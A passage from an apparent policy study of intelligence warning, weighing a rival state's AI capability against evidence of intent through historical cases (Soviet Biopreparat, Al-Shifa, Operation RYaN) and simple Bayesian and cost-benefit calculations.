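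Sarah Kreps, in her chapter, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's AI capabilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Even if Kreps is right about capabilities, openness would leave states unsure of each other's intentions. State B could publish every test score it has, and State A would still not know what State B's defence ministry wanted the models for.

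### When rivals treat a company as the state

So far, State A has treated State B's AI companies as separate from State B's government, but rivals don't always make that distinction. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It was built by Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent company. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

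The Chinese researchers may have been wrong about that laboratory, but their assumption was not absurd. Patell and Guest point out that a government can buy capabilities from companies that remain independent, and that the two may grow closer. The US Defense Department has already given awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Bick and Potter write that China's party-state ties its political authority to state-owned enterprises, venture capital and universities to steer money into strategic industries. They want intelligence services to map such networks in detail, which seems more useful than a general rule about whether companies are arms of the state.

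Evidence would be useful to State A if it showed a specific link between State B's companies and the people who would build a weapon. A defence ministry contract for logistics software would be almost no evidence of a biological weapon. A military laboratory's request for a biology model with its refusals removed would be much stronger evidence, although a laboratory working on vaccines might request the same thing.

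### Intent can change faster than capability

Even a correct judgement of intent goes out of date. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In the standard theory of signalling, a state has a fixed "type", such as aggressive or restrained, which others try to work out. In practice, governments change, and the people in them change their minds. Patell and Guest add that a leader with modest aims today might want more once dominance comes within reach.

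The strongest argument for watching capability is that intentions can change while the weapons remain. In the 1970s the United States sold advanced fighter aircraft to Iran, then an ally. After the 1979 revolution, a hostile government owned the same aircraft. Judging the Shah's intentions correctly would not have helped an American analyst judge his successors', but a list of Iran's aircraft would still have been accurate.

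The argument is weaker for a biological weapon, because the years of testing and production would give State A time to notice a change of intent, and stronger for a cyber weapon, which would give it very little. But an ally's government can also change, and State A does not put a standing warning on every ally with skilled programmers. The possibility that State B's intentions will change is a reason to keep measuring them, but State A cannot predict from it which way they will go.

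State A's paragraph on State B's intentions is short for now because State A knows of no order to build a weapon, no work on delivering one, and no link between the companies' models and a weapons laboratory. State A should say how hard it has looked for each. The paragraph also needs a date and a list of events that would lead State A to rewrite it, such as a change of government or the transfer of a biology institute from the health ministry to the defence ministry.

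## Judging defensive biological and chemical research

State A planned to rewrite its paragraph on intentions if State B moved a biology institute from the health ministry to the defence ministry. Even that move would be ambiguous, because armies have good reason to study the diseases and poisons that an enemy might use on them. Governments have mistaken defensive or civilian research for weapons work, and have also overlooked some very large weapons programmes.

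### Why defence looks like attack

Scientists have to test a vaccine, detector or gas mask against the agent, or something very like it, to know whether it works. Biological weapons do most harm as aerosols, clouds of particles fine enough to lodge in the lungs, so a realistic test may also involve making one. The surest way to find out whether a rival could produce a strain that defeats the vaccine is to produce such a strain.

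Koblentz's *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004) explains why defenders feel pressed to go that far. Most medical defences work against only one agent. A new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three. A defender who waited for proof of which agent the other side was making would therefore be years late.

He concludes that the means of researching, producing and testing a biological weapon are virtually identical to those used in defensive programmes and ordinary industry. Defensive programmes also keep some secrets for good reasons. In 1970 the US government promised to run its defensive programme as openly as possible, but reserved the right to classify studies of the country's vulnerabilities, which would help an attacker.

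The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but not research. In his testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) recalls that a British draft would have banned research and provided for inspections, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Malet (2012) argues that allowing defensive work fed a security dilemma in which states intensified their experiments with the same pathogens.

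Capability therefore hardly narrows the list of suspects. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 100 states could develop biological weapons. In 2002 the State Department named eight that it thought were breaking the convention. A standing warning based on capability would have covered over ninety states that the department did not name.

### The German programme that the Allies feared

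During the First World War Germany tried to infect livestock in the United States that were bound for Europe, according to UNIDIR (2000), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In 1934 the British journalist Wickham Steed published documents of doubtful authenticity that he said described German experiments with spreading bacteria in foreign underground railways. During the Second World War Allied intelligence officers repeatedly reported that Germany might use botulinum toxin, especially as the Allies prepared to invade Normandy.

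The Allies inferred that a ruthless government with excellent microbiologists would have a serious weapons programme. *Development of Effective Medical Countermeasures Against the Main Biowarfare Agents*, a medical review, reports that this concern led the United States to start making botulinum toxin itself. American laboratories also prepared more than a million doses of vaccine against the toxin before the Normandy landings. Koblentz describes Allied crash programmes that covered both offensive weapons and defences.

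Hitler had in fact forbidden the development of biological weapons, and German scientists did very little offensive research. British and American teams examined the evidence after the war. In October 1945 the chairman of Britain's Biological Warfare Intelligence Committee (1945) reported that they had questioned practically everyone known to have been involved, found that the accounts agreed, and located the files.

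Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* describes some German research that continued at more than one institute despite Hitler's decision. In January 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the creation of an insect research institute at the Dachau concentration camp. A later study, whose abstract appears in Arms Control Law's *Deciding on emergency assistance in case of biological weapons use*, finds that the research protocols of the institute's director confirm an offensive research programme. The Allies were therefore wrong about German policy and the scale of the work, but they were right about at least one laboratory.

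Koblentz attributes the mistake to a misreading of German intentions. The Allies' response could easily have caused a second mistake. An army that means to release a toxin will want to protect its own soldiers first, so a German spy who heard about the million doses might reasonably have reported that the Allies were planning an attack. If he had then looked for the toxin, he would have found the Americans making it.

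### The nerve agents the Allies did not have

The opposite misjudgement concerned nerve agents, which Germany had and the Allies did not. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at I.G. Farben, discovered tabun in December 1936 while looking for insecticides, and found the more toxic sarin two years later. Germany's tabun factory began operating in 1942.

In May 1943 Hitler met Otto Ambros, a senior I.G. Farben chemist, to discuss poison gas. Ambros testified at his postwar trial before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Hitler said Germany had a monopoly of tabun. Ambros replied that he had good reason to think it was known abroad, because tabun had appeared in publications as early as 1902 and sarin in patents. He also said that if Germany used these gases, other countries would very soon be making far more of them.

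von Hippel (2022) offers a further reason for Ambros's belief. American scientific journals had stopped publishing in related areas of chemistry, which to a German chemist could suggest a secret weapon. The censors were actually protecting DDT, an insecticide that the Germans already knew about.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Von Hippel says only that the silence may have misled Ambros, and Ambros himself cited publications and patents. As a defendant, Ambros also had a strong motive to present himself as the man who had talked Hitler out of gas warfare. Dinan argues in a HistoryNet article that Ambros knowingly misled Hitler, since the patent was secret and the older literature did not mention tabun. If Dinan is right, there was no intelligence failure.

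If the belief was sincere, it probably did some good by giving Hitler another reason not to use the gas. But he had several others. He had been gassed himself in 1918, Allied bombing was disrupting German industry, and Churchill had publicly promised to retaliate with the gases Britain already had.

American officers meanwhile heard rumours of the real weapon and doubted them. The U.S. War Department's *Nerve Gas* (1942), an intelligence bulletin from June of that year, passed on unconfirmed reports that Germany had used such a gas in Russia. It added that American chemists knew of no practicable agent with those properties, although investigations would continue. The chemists seem to have reasoned that nobody could make what they could not. Ambros, if he was honest, also judged other countries by his own country's capability, and assumed they could make what Germany had made.

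A gap in publication may mean that someone is hiding something, but it doesn't show what. If State B's biologists suddenly stopped publishing, State A would need to find out what they had been working on and who had told them to stop.

### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. American officials believed it was linked to the development of chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Koblentz notes that some in the administration doubted the intelligence and the legal case, but fear outweighed their doubts. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what they would say if they spared the plant and nerve gas was then released in the New York subway.

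The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials also pointed to financial links between the factory, Sudan's military industry and Osama bin Laden. They inferred that the factory helped produce VX.

Critics disputed nearly every step of this argument. The agent had taken the soil from outside the factory's grounds, so the chemical could have come from somewhere else. Some chemists thought the laboratory might have mistaken a pesticide residue for EMPTA. American officials said EMPTA had no commercial use, but other specialists could think of legitimate uses. The US government did not release the sample for independent testing. A chemist hired by the factory's owner later found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins, although the owner had an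 interest in that result and months had passed.

Weakness at each step matters because the steps depend on one another. For illustration, suppose the argument needs four things to be true: the agent took the sample where he said he did, the laboratory identified the chemical correctly, the chemical came from the factory, and its presence there meant weapons work. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is:

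0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

An official who found each step convincing could still be looking at a conclusion that was more likely false than true.

The Al-Shifa factory was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines. On the day of the strike, an American intelligence official told reporters that he knew of no commercial products from it, although its medicines were sold in Khartoum pharmacies. Some of the officials involved continued to defend the decision to strike, but no independent evidence has publicly confirmed that the plant made or stored anything for a weapon. It was probably a false alarm. The analysts had looked much harder for signs of a weapon than for signs of an ordinary business.

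### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that came close to the line between defence and offence. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb designed to spread germs, to learn how well it worked. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and made harmless bacteria in it. Koblentz puts the cost of Bacchus at $1.6 million. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, and to test the American vaccine against it.

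The legal argument depends on Article I of the convention, which has two parts. The first bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The second bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

Defenders of Jefferson could rely on the first part, since a small amount of a strain used to test a vaccine has a protective justification. Bacchus was also fairly easy to defend, because the plant made nothing dangerous. Clear Vision was harder to defend, since the second part contains no exception for protective work. Critics argued that a copy of a germ bomb is a means of delivery, whatever its builder wants to learn from it. The government's defenders replied that the copies lacked a fuse and other working parts, and that nobody had designed them for a hostile purpose.

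On the wording alone, the critics seem to have the better case on Clear Vision. The American reading makes legality depend on the builder's purpose, which another state cannot observe. If inspectors had found the same three projects in Iraq, Washington would almost certainly have called them a weapons programme.

The secrecy of the projects made matters worse. According to Koblentz, officials had not reported some of the work to the National Security Council or included it in the country's annual treaty declarations. He gives an older example of the same problem. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but in 1975 congressional investigators discovered that CIA scientists had kept a small stock of toxins they should have destroyed. A foreign analyst who found that stock would have been wrong to infer that the president had approved it.

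### Accusations against laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories did handle dangerous pathogens, and the Pentagon had helped pay for them through a programme that secures and converts former Soviet weapons facilities. Russia presented these facts as proof of an offensive programme. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories monitored disease.

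Russia requested a formal consultation under the convention, held in Geneva that September, which ended without agreement. It then complained to the United Nations Security Council and proposed that a commission of the Council's fifteen members investigate. On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed because it needed nine votes in favour. Governments may abstain to avoid offending either side, so the result is a poor measure of what those ten believed, though it does show that Russia had persuaded almost none of them to act.

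These accusations followed many similar ones. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, examines earlier charges against laboratories with American support. It finds all the charges false and sees little doubt that the Russian government knew this. Most of the accused laboratories had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme before becoming public health laboratories, so Moscow was unusually well placed to know their history. From 1998 onwards, senior officers who had run Russia's own offensive programmes helped revive the old stories.

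That work covers the years before the Ukrainian case, so it cannot establish what Russian officials believed in 2022, but it does make honest error a less likely explanation. Russia's request for an investigation is only weak evidence that it was sincere, because Russia would have sat on the commission and lost little when the Council refused.

An accuser's conduct is better evidence of sincerity than the accusation itself. The Allies spent money and scarce laboratory time on protection against German germs, mostly in secret, with no audience to impress. The American officials who ordered the strike on Al-Shifa took a serious diplomatic risk and evidently believed the evidence they acted on. A government that publicises a terrible threat but does little to protect its own people probably does not believe the threat is real. This test can fail, because a government may lack the means to protect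 anyone. Its private files would be much better evidence, but they usually become available decades too late.

### The programme that Western services missed

At the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. Leitenberg, who wrote the standard history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas, describes 40 to 50 facilities under a new organisation, Biopreparat, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. CISSM's summary of the history describes Biopreparat as ostensibly civilian. The organisation's secret task, code-named Ferment, was to use genetic engineering to create strains that had never existed in nature.

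At least seven or eight plants stood ready for wartime production. They could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. In nuclear latency terms, this was a deliberately prepared breakout capability, with a short lead time to production. An inspector who counted only existing stocks would have missed most of this capacity.

Western services had very little evidence. Koblentz quotes a 1970 American government report that called useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling "nonexistent". One strong sign appeared in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the laboratory, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Investigators who reached the city in the early 1990s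 showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

The services learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American analysts doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities based on what he told them. In a later piece for Rorotoko, a website where scholars discuss their books, Koblentz, however, calls American intelligence on the programme "better than commonly understood". The services had suspected that a programme existed but had not grasped its size or sophistication.

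The Soviet case was not unique. The US military also grossly underestimated Japan's wartime biological programme until it could question captured personnel. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it knew enough to vaccinate some of its troops against Iraq's two main agents but failed to identify the main production plant, at al-Hakam.

By 2003 American agencies were overestimating Iraq instead. Soon after the invasion, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency described two trailers found in Iraq as the strongest evidence yet of a hidden programme. State Department analysts and British specialists disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. Analysts had missed al-Hakam and understandably feared missing its successor.

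### What Soviet leaders believed about American research

One explanation for the Soviet expansion is that leaders in Moscow thought the United States was cheating too. American agencies had given them some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that it was continuing in secret. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

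Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the summary of their 2012 book in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, and so given the Soviet programme some impetus. The Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that a false belief about American anthrax production "may have led to" the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

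Two years later, Leitenberg testified that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had reached this conclusion after interviews with former Soviet officials and senior scientists in the programme. This is compatible with his earlier position if the deception influenced how much anthrax the programme made but not whether the programme would exist. Even so, his emphasis had clearly changed, and he was firmer than before.

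The documents are inconclusive. The American deception does not appear in the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and officials writing fifteen years after the decision had little reason to record what had prompted it. The interviews may be more informative, though former officials might not want to admit that the Americans had fooled them.

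The timing supports Leitenberg's later view. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when by his account no other country had one, and it survived every later change in American policy. It also continued after Soviet intelligence had spent years failing to find any site in the United States where a secret programme could be operating. Soviet leaders seem to have wanted the weapons whatever they believed about America, though a false belief may have made the work easier to justify.

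The deception was reckless even on this reading. Whoever designed it meant to mislead Soviet scientists but instead gave Soviet officials an argument that the new treaty was a trap. This also means a Soviet official could have sincerely believed in a hidden American programme while his colleagues were inventing stories about American germ attacks for foreign newspapers.

### Signs that separated the cases

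The Soviet programme and the American projects of 2001 both involved bomblets, modified anthrax and considerable secrecy, but in hindsight they differ on several points.

| Sign | Soviet programme after 1972 | American projects revealed in 2001 | What outsiders could see at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Plants able to make thousands of tons within a year of an order | A small plant that made harmless bacteria | Large buildings, but not their purpose |
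| Delivery | Spray systems for bombers and munitions filled with bomblets, tested with 13 agents by 1990 | Copies of one bomblet, without a fuse | Satellites could photograph the Soviet test island, but not what the tests were for |
| Secrecy | Higher classification than nuclear weapons, behind a civilian front | Hidden from parts of the government and left out of some declarations | Neither, until insiders talked |
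| Control | A directorate of the General Staff, preparing for war | Intelligence and defence agencies studying threats | Very little on the Soviet side before the defections |

Quantity most clearly separates defensive work from offensive work. Koblentz cites a World Health Organization estimate that 50 kg of anthrax could cause 200,000 casualties in a medium-sized city. One thousand tonnes is 20,000 times as much, and no vaccine trial could need that amount. A small quantity is consistent with defensive research but doesn't rule out offensive use, because it is also enough for sabotage or an assassination.

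Delivery work is a less certain sign of an offensive programme than it seems, because a defender may also build a bomblet, as Clear Vision shows. Delivery work at the scale of an armed force is much harder to explain as defence. The Soviet military fitted spray systems to medium bombers, and someone studying a threat would not need a fleet of them. Once analysts knew about the spray systems, they could infer the likely targets from the bombers' range. Leitenberg notes that the bombers could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the weapons must have been meant for Europe and China.

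Secrecy hardly distinguishes the cases, since both governments hid their work. It can even hide a programme from the leaders whose intentions an analyst is trying to judge. Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that Mikhail Gorbachev knew the Soviet programme existed and lied about it to Western leaders. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador at the time, thought the top leaders probably did not know everything. Both may be right, because Soviet officers routinely lied to Gorbachev about the details.

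In May 1990 Gorbachev signed a secret decree to halt Biopreparat's weapons research. General Yury Kalinin, who ran the organisation, had inserted a loophole that preserved its funding, and he kept the decree from the directors of its institutes. If a Western spy had obtained the decree, it would have looked like the best possible evidence that the leadership had decided to stop, but the work would still have continued.

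If State B's biology institute moved to the defence ministry, State A could look for production far beyond what vaccine trials need and for contact with the people who equip aircraft or missiles. It should also look for evidence of ordinary work, such as vaccines that reach clinics and researchers who still publish. Satellites and purchase records would provide some of this evidence. State A would depend on an inside source for the rest, and the West waited almost eighteen years after the Central Committee's decision for such a source, Pasechnik.

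## Deciding when to warn

State A has to decide whether its evidence on State B's capability and intentions justifies a warning. AI capability alone is a good reason for State A to tell its own planners that some of their defences may stop working, but a poor reason for a standing warning about State B, because so many peaceful states have the same capability.

### The case for warning on capability

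Analysts can often warn of a class of threats before they know how to create any of them, as Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. For example, an analyst could warn that AI may find new ways to track submarines, even if the analyst doesn't know which physical effect the method would use.

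Generous and colleagues worry most about problems that need several kinds of expertise but have solutions that are easy to check, such as code-breaking and detecting undersea vehicles. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Each long shot then costs roughly a million dollars. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, a million dollars would buy more than three million attempts, so the agents would be the better choice even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed.

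This reasoning depends on being able to check results easily, so it applies much better to codes than to germs, which scientists still have to test in a laboratory.

Defences also take a long time to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Planners have to guess what science will make possible over that period. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI program, predicted protein structures with near-experimental accuracy, which an analyst extrapolating from two decades of slow progress would have expected in the 2070s.

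A weapon could also arrive suddenly. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that very advanced AI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike so complete that the victim could not strike back. It would be too late for State A to start building its defences after such a strike.

A rival may develop an AI-enabled weapon with few visible signs. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will let states make major discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders notice almost nothing. If so, traditional indicators would lose much of their value, although Pruet and colleagues think new ones might appear. For a cyber weapon, evidence of intent may also come only with the attack.

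Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, makes a more general argument against waiting. She thinks armed forces should base their plans on ambiguous warning, because they may never get any other kind. She describes American officers who spent over 90 minutes trying to define an unmistakable sign of war and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US navy issued a war warning, and its intelligence officers knew that Japan was preparing for war, but the commanders in Hawaii were still waiting for something clearer when the attack came.

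All this is a strong reason to start defensive work early, but very little of it is about any particular rival, as with the oceanographers' method for finding submarines.

Generous and colleagues also concede that they know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They find little comfort in this because a country with such a breakthrough would keep it secret. This caution is sensible, but it means that a lack of known breakthroughs, however long it lasts, could never count as evidence against the warning. Their interests and OpenAI's are also a reason for some caution, since the laboratory would do much of the work they recommend and OpenAI sells the technology. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent either.

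Their proposed remedy is more useful than their warning. They want American laboratories to attempt these problems at scale, because no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would find. State A's navy would have a specific reason for alarm if the state's own agents found a way to track its submarines, and somewhat less reason for alarm if they failed after a serious effort.

### How much capability changes the odds

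A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows that capability is a weak sign of a weapons programme. Imagine 1,000 states like State B, of which 20, or 2 per cent, have a secret programme to build an AI-enabled weapon. Suppose that 95 per cent of the states with a programme have strong AI research capability, as do 60 per cent of those without one.

Nineteen of the 20 states with a programme then have the capability, and so do 588 of the other 980. An analyst who warned about every capable state would name 607 states, 588 of them wrongly. The chance that any one of the 607 has a programme is 19 ÷ 607, or about 3.1 per cent. Learning that State B has the capability therefore raises the estimated chance that it has a programme by about one percentage point.

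Analysts can do the same calculation with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign appears when the programme exists than when it does not. The rule works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

Odds after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

For AI capability the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. Now suppose State A finds something more specific, such as a contract linking an AI company to a weapons laboratory. If that sign appears in 60 per cent of states with a programme and 5 per cent of those without, its ratio is 12:

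0.02 ÷ 0.98 × 1.58 × 12 ≈ 0.39

Odds of 0.39 correspond to a chance of about 28 per cent, so State B probably still has no programme. The specific sign accounts for nearly all of the increase in the odds.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate, which nobody knows well. The last column gives the result if State A looks for the specific sign and doesn't find it.

| Starting chance | With AI capability | With capability and the specific sign | With capability but no specific sign |
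|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 28% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 15% | 68% | 6.9% |

An analyst who starts at 10 per cent reaches 15 per cent before seeing anything specific, and might reasonably think that justifies a warning. But most of that 15 per cent comes from the starting estimate, so the analyst should be able to defend that estimate with evidence about State B other than its AI.

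Multiplying the two ratios assumes that they are independent. Among states without a programme, for example, the specific sign must be equally common in those with AI capability and those without. This is often false. A military laboratory can ask for a biology model with its refusals removed only if the country has such models. When a sign can appear only in capable states, its ratio already accounts for the capability, so the ratio of 12 applies to the original 2 per cent and gives about 20 per cent instead of 28.

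Very few countries have a leading model, so 60 per cent may be too high. That rarity alone doesn't make having a leading model strong evidence of a programme. If 10 per cent of states with a programme had a leading model and 8 per cent of those without did, the ratio would be only 1.25. A rare capability would be strong evidence if states mostly acquired it to build weapons, but so far companies have built leading models mostly to sell them.

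### Alarms that never stop

False alarms also affect how leaders respond to later warnings. In the example above, about 97 per cent of the warnings based on capability would be false. Davis found that officials remember false alarms and become reluctant to pay for defences they may not need. Some of these alarms were right when they were given, but the enemy then called off the attack it was preparing. One senior policymaker was indignant about regular warning lists, which he thought analysts filled to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

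An enemy can make its preparations for an attack look routine. From the late 1960s, as Copple describes, Egypt held a yearly exercise near the Suez Canal that rehearsed an invasion, so that Israeli analysts would come to expect a surge of troops. About a week before the war of October 1973, Egypt announced that it was calling up reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced the release of 20,000 of them. It attacked two days later. Israel had counted on 48 hours of clear warning, but it began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

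Copple concludes from this that Israel should not have waited for certainty. But Israel could not have mobilised fully for each exercise, and each year without an attack made the next surge look more ordinary. State B could do something similar by announcing a military AI project every spring until State A's analysts stopped paying attention to the announcements.

Leaders can't tell from a standing warning when to act. Suppose they read in January, June and December that State B has dangerous AI capability. If State B had started a weapons programme in July, the December warning would still be the same as the June one.

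### The Soviet watch for a nuclear attack

The Soviet Union maintained something close to a standing warning for about ten years. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, introduced Operation RYaN at a secret meeting of its officers on 25 March 1981, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a telegram with detailed instructions for a "permanent operational assignment" to watch for NATO preparations. Unredacted (2014), the archive's blog, describes the telegram as the most comprehensive account of the operation.

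In the first of RYaN's two parts, officers abroad were to look for signs that the West was preparing to attack. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* lists some of the signs the KGB considered, including full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, museums closing to move their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB catalogue described in the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* contains 292 indicators. Many have innocent explanations, and with a list that long, some will nearly always be present somewhere.

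The second part was a computer model of the balance of power. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes an American review that describes a database of over 40,000 weighted elements, with more than 200 KGB employees entering new data. According to that review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, so they wanted the model to show when the Soviet Union had become dangerously weak.

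In Singer's terms, the KGB assumed a high value for American intent and measured capability. The United States could have triggered a warning by growing richer and buying better weapons, whatever its president intended. An analyst who treats State B's lead in AI as a warning in itself makes the same assumption about State B's intent.

The dispute over RYaN concerns what happened in November 1983. From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The National Security Archive lists features that Soviet observers could have misread. The exercise was part of a larger series in which 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and several times mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes".

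In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence initially judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their statements to the contrary as propaganda. President Reagan was less certain. According to the National Security Archive (2013), he read the reports of Soviet military activity and wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us".

After reviewing hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 officials, the advisory board shared Reagan's doubt in 1990. It concluded that the fear had been real and that the United States might unknowingly have put relations "on a hair trigger". The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by its historian Benjamin Fischer, also calls the war scare real in the title of its conclusion.

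Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and reached a very different view. He traces the claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war mainly to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. In Miles's account, RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its managers did not settle the final list of indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. Miles found no document in which Soviet-bloc leaders considered that the exercise might hide an attack, or thought of striking first. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also concludes that the claim that RYaN was central to a crisis that November is probably wrong.

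Even the military facts are disputed. The board reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during the exercise. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes Miles's finding that the alert began and ended before the exercise.

Miles seems to have the better evidence on the exercise itself, because he used papers from the Soviet side, and Western officials' belief that Moscow was frightened does not prove that it was. But the KGB's main archives remain closed, so nobody can be certain what Soviet leaders feared. There is much stronger evidence that they worried about American superiority and ordered their intelligence services to watch for an attack.

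RYaN is a poor precedent for a standing warning, even if it brought nobody close to war. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". On the model's assumptions, the United States should have been most tempted to attack around 1990 and 1991, when the Soviet Union was at its weakest, but it did not attack. The KGB was still producing regular reports in 1991, two years after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Nobody seems to have decided in advance what evidence would end the watch.

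If the advisory board was right, the danger included preventive war as well as wasted effort. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's AI. Preventive war becomes more attractive to leaders who fear that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Mitre similarly tells the senators that states will act on the capabilities they think a rival has. Analysts who warn of sudden, decisive weapons therefore need to state how much of the warning rests on evidence and how much on what AI might one day do.

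### What one estimate can justify

The advisory board mainly criticized the method of the 1984 analysts, who had chosen one explanation and argued away facts that did not fit it. The board proposed comparative risk assessment, in which analysts set out a few possible explanations and weigh each by the probability that it is true and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought that Soviet alarm was probably propaganda. The possibility that the fear was real would still have deserved attention, because provoking a frightened nuclear power would have been far worse than taking propaganda too seriously.

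This method leaves out the cost of acting on an explanation that turns out to be false. Putting that cost in gives a rule for when a measure is worth taking:

Probability > cost of the measure ÷ (loss × share of the loss averted)

Suppose, again for illustration, that an attack with State B's weapon would cost State A 100 units.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Worth taking if the probability is above |
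|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap defence | 1 | All | 1% |
| Expensive defence | 5 | Half | 10% |
| Attack on State B's laboratories | 50 | Half | 100%, so never |

With capability as the only evidence, the estimate was 3.1 per cent, which is enough to justify the cheap defence but not the expensive one. With the specific sign, it was 28 per cent, which is enough to justify both. Neither estimate could justify the attack, because even if State A were certain that the weapon existed and would be used, it would lose 50 by attacking to prevent a loss of 50. State A can therefore accept an estimate as sound, spend money on defence because of it, and still refuse to use force.

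The figures are heavily simplified. Few defences avert a whole loss, and if the cheap one averted only a third, it would be worth taking only when the probability of the loss was above 3 per cent, which is barely below the estimate. The probability in the rule also has to be the chance of suffering the loss, which is lower than the chance that a programme exists, since many programmes never produce a weapon and many weapons are never used. But software repairs and disease surveillance also protect State A against criminals and natural epidemics. For these defences, the relevant probability is the chance of the loss from any cause, which could easily be higher than the figure for State B alone.

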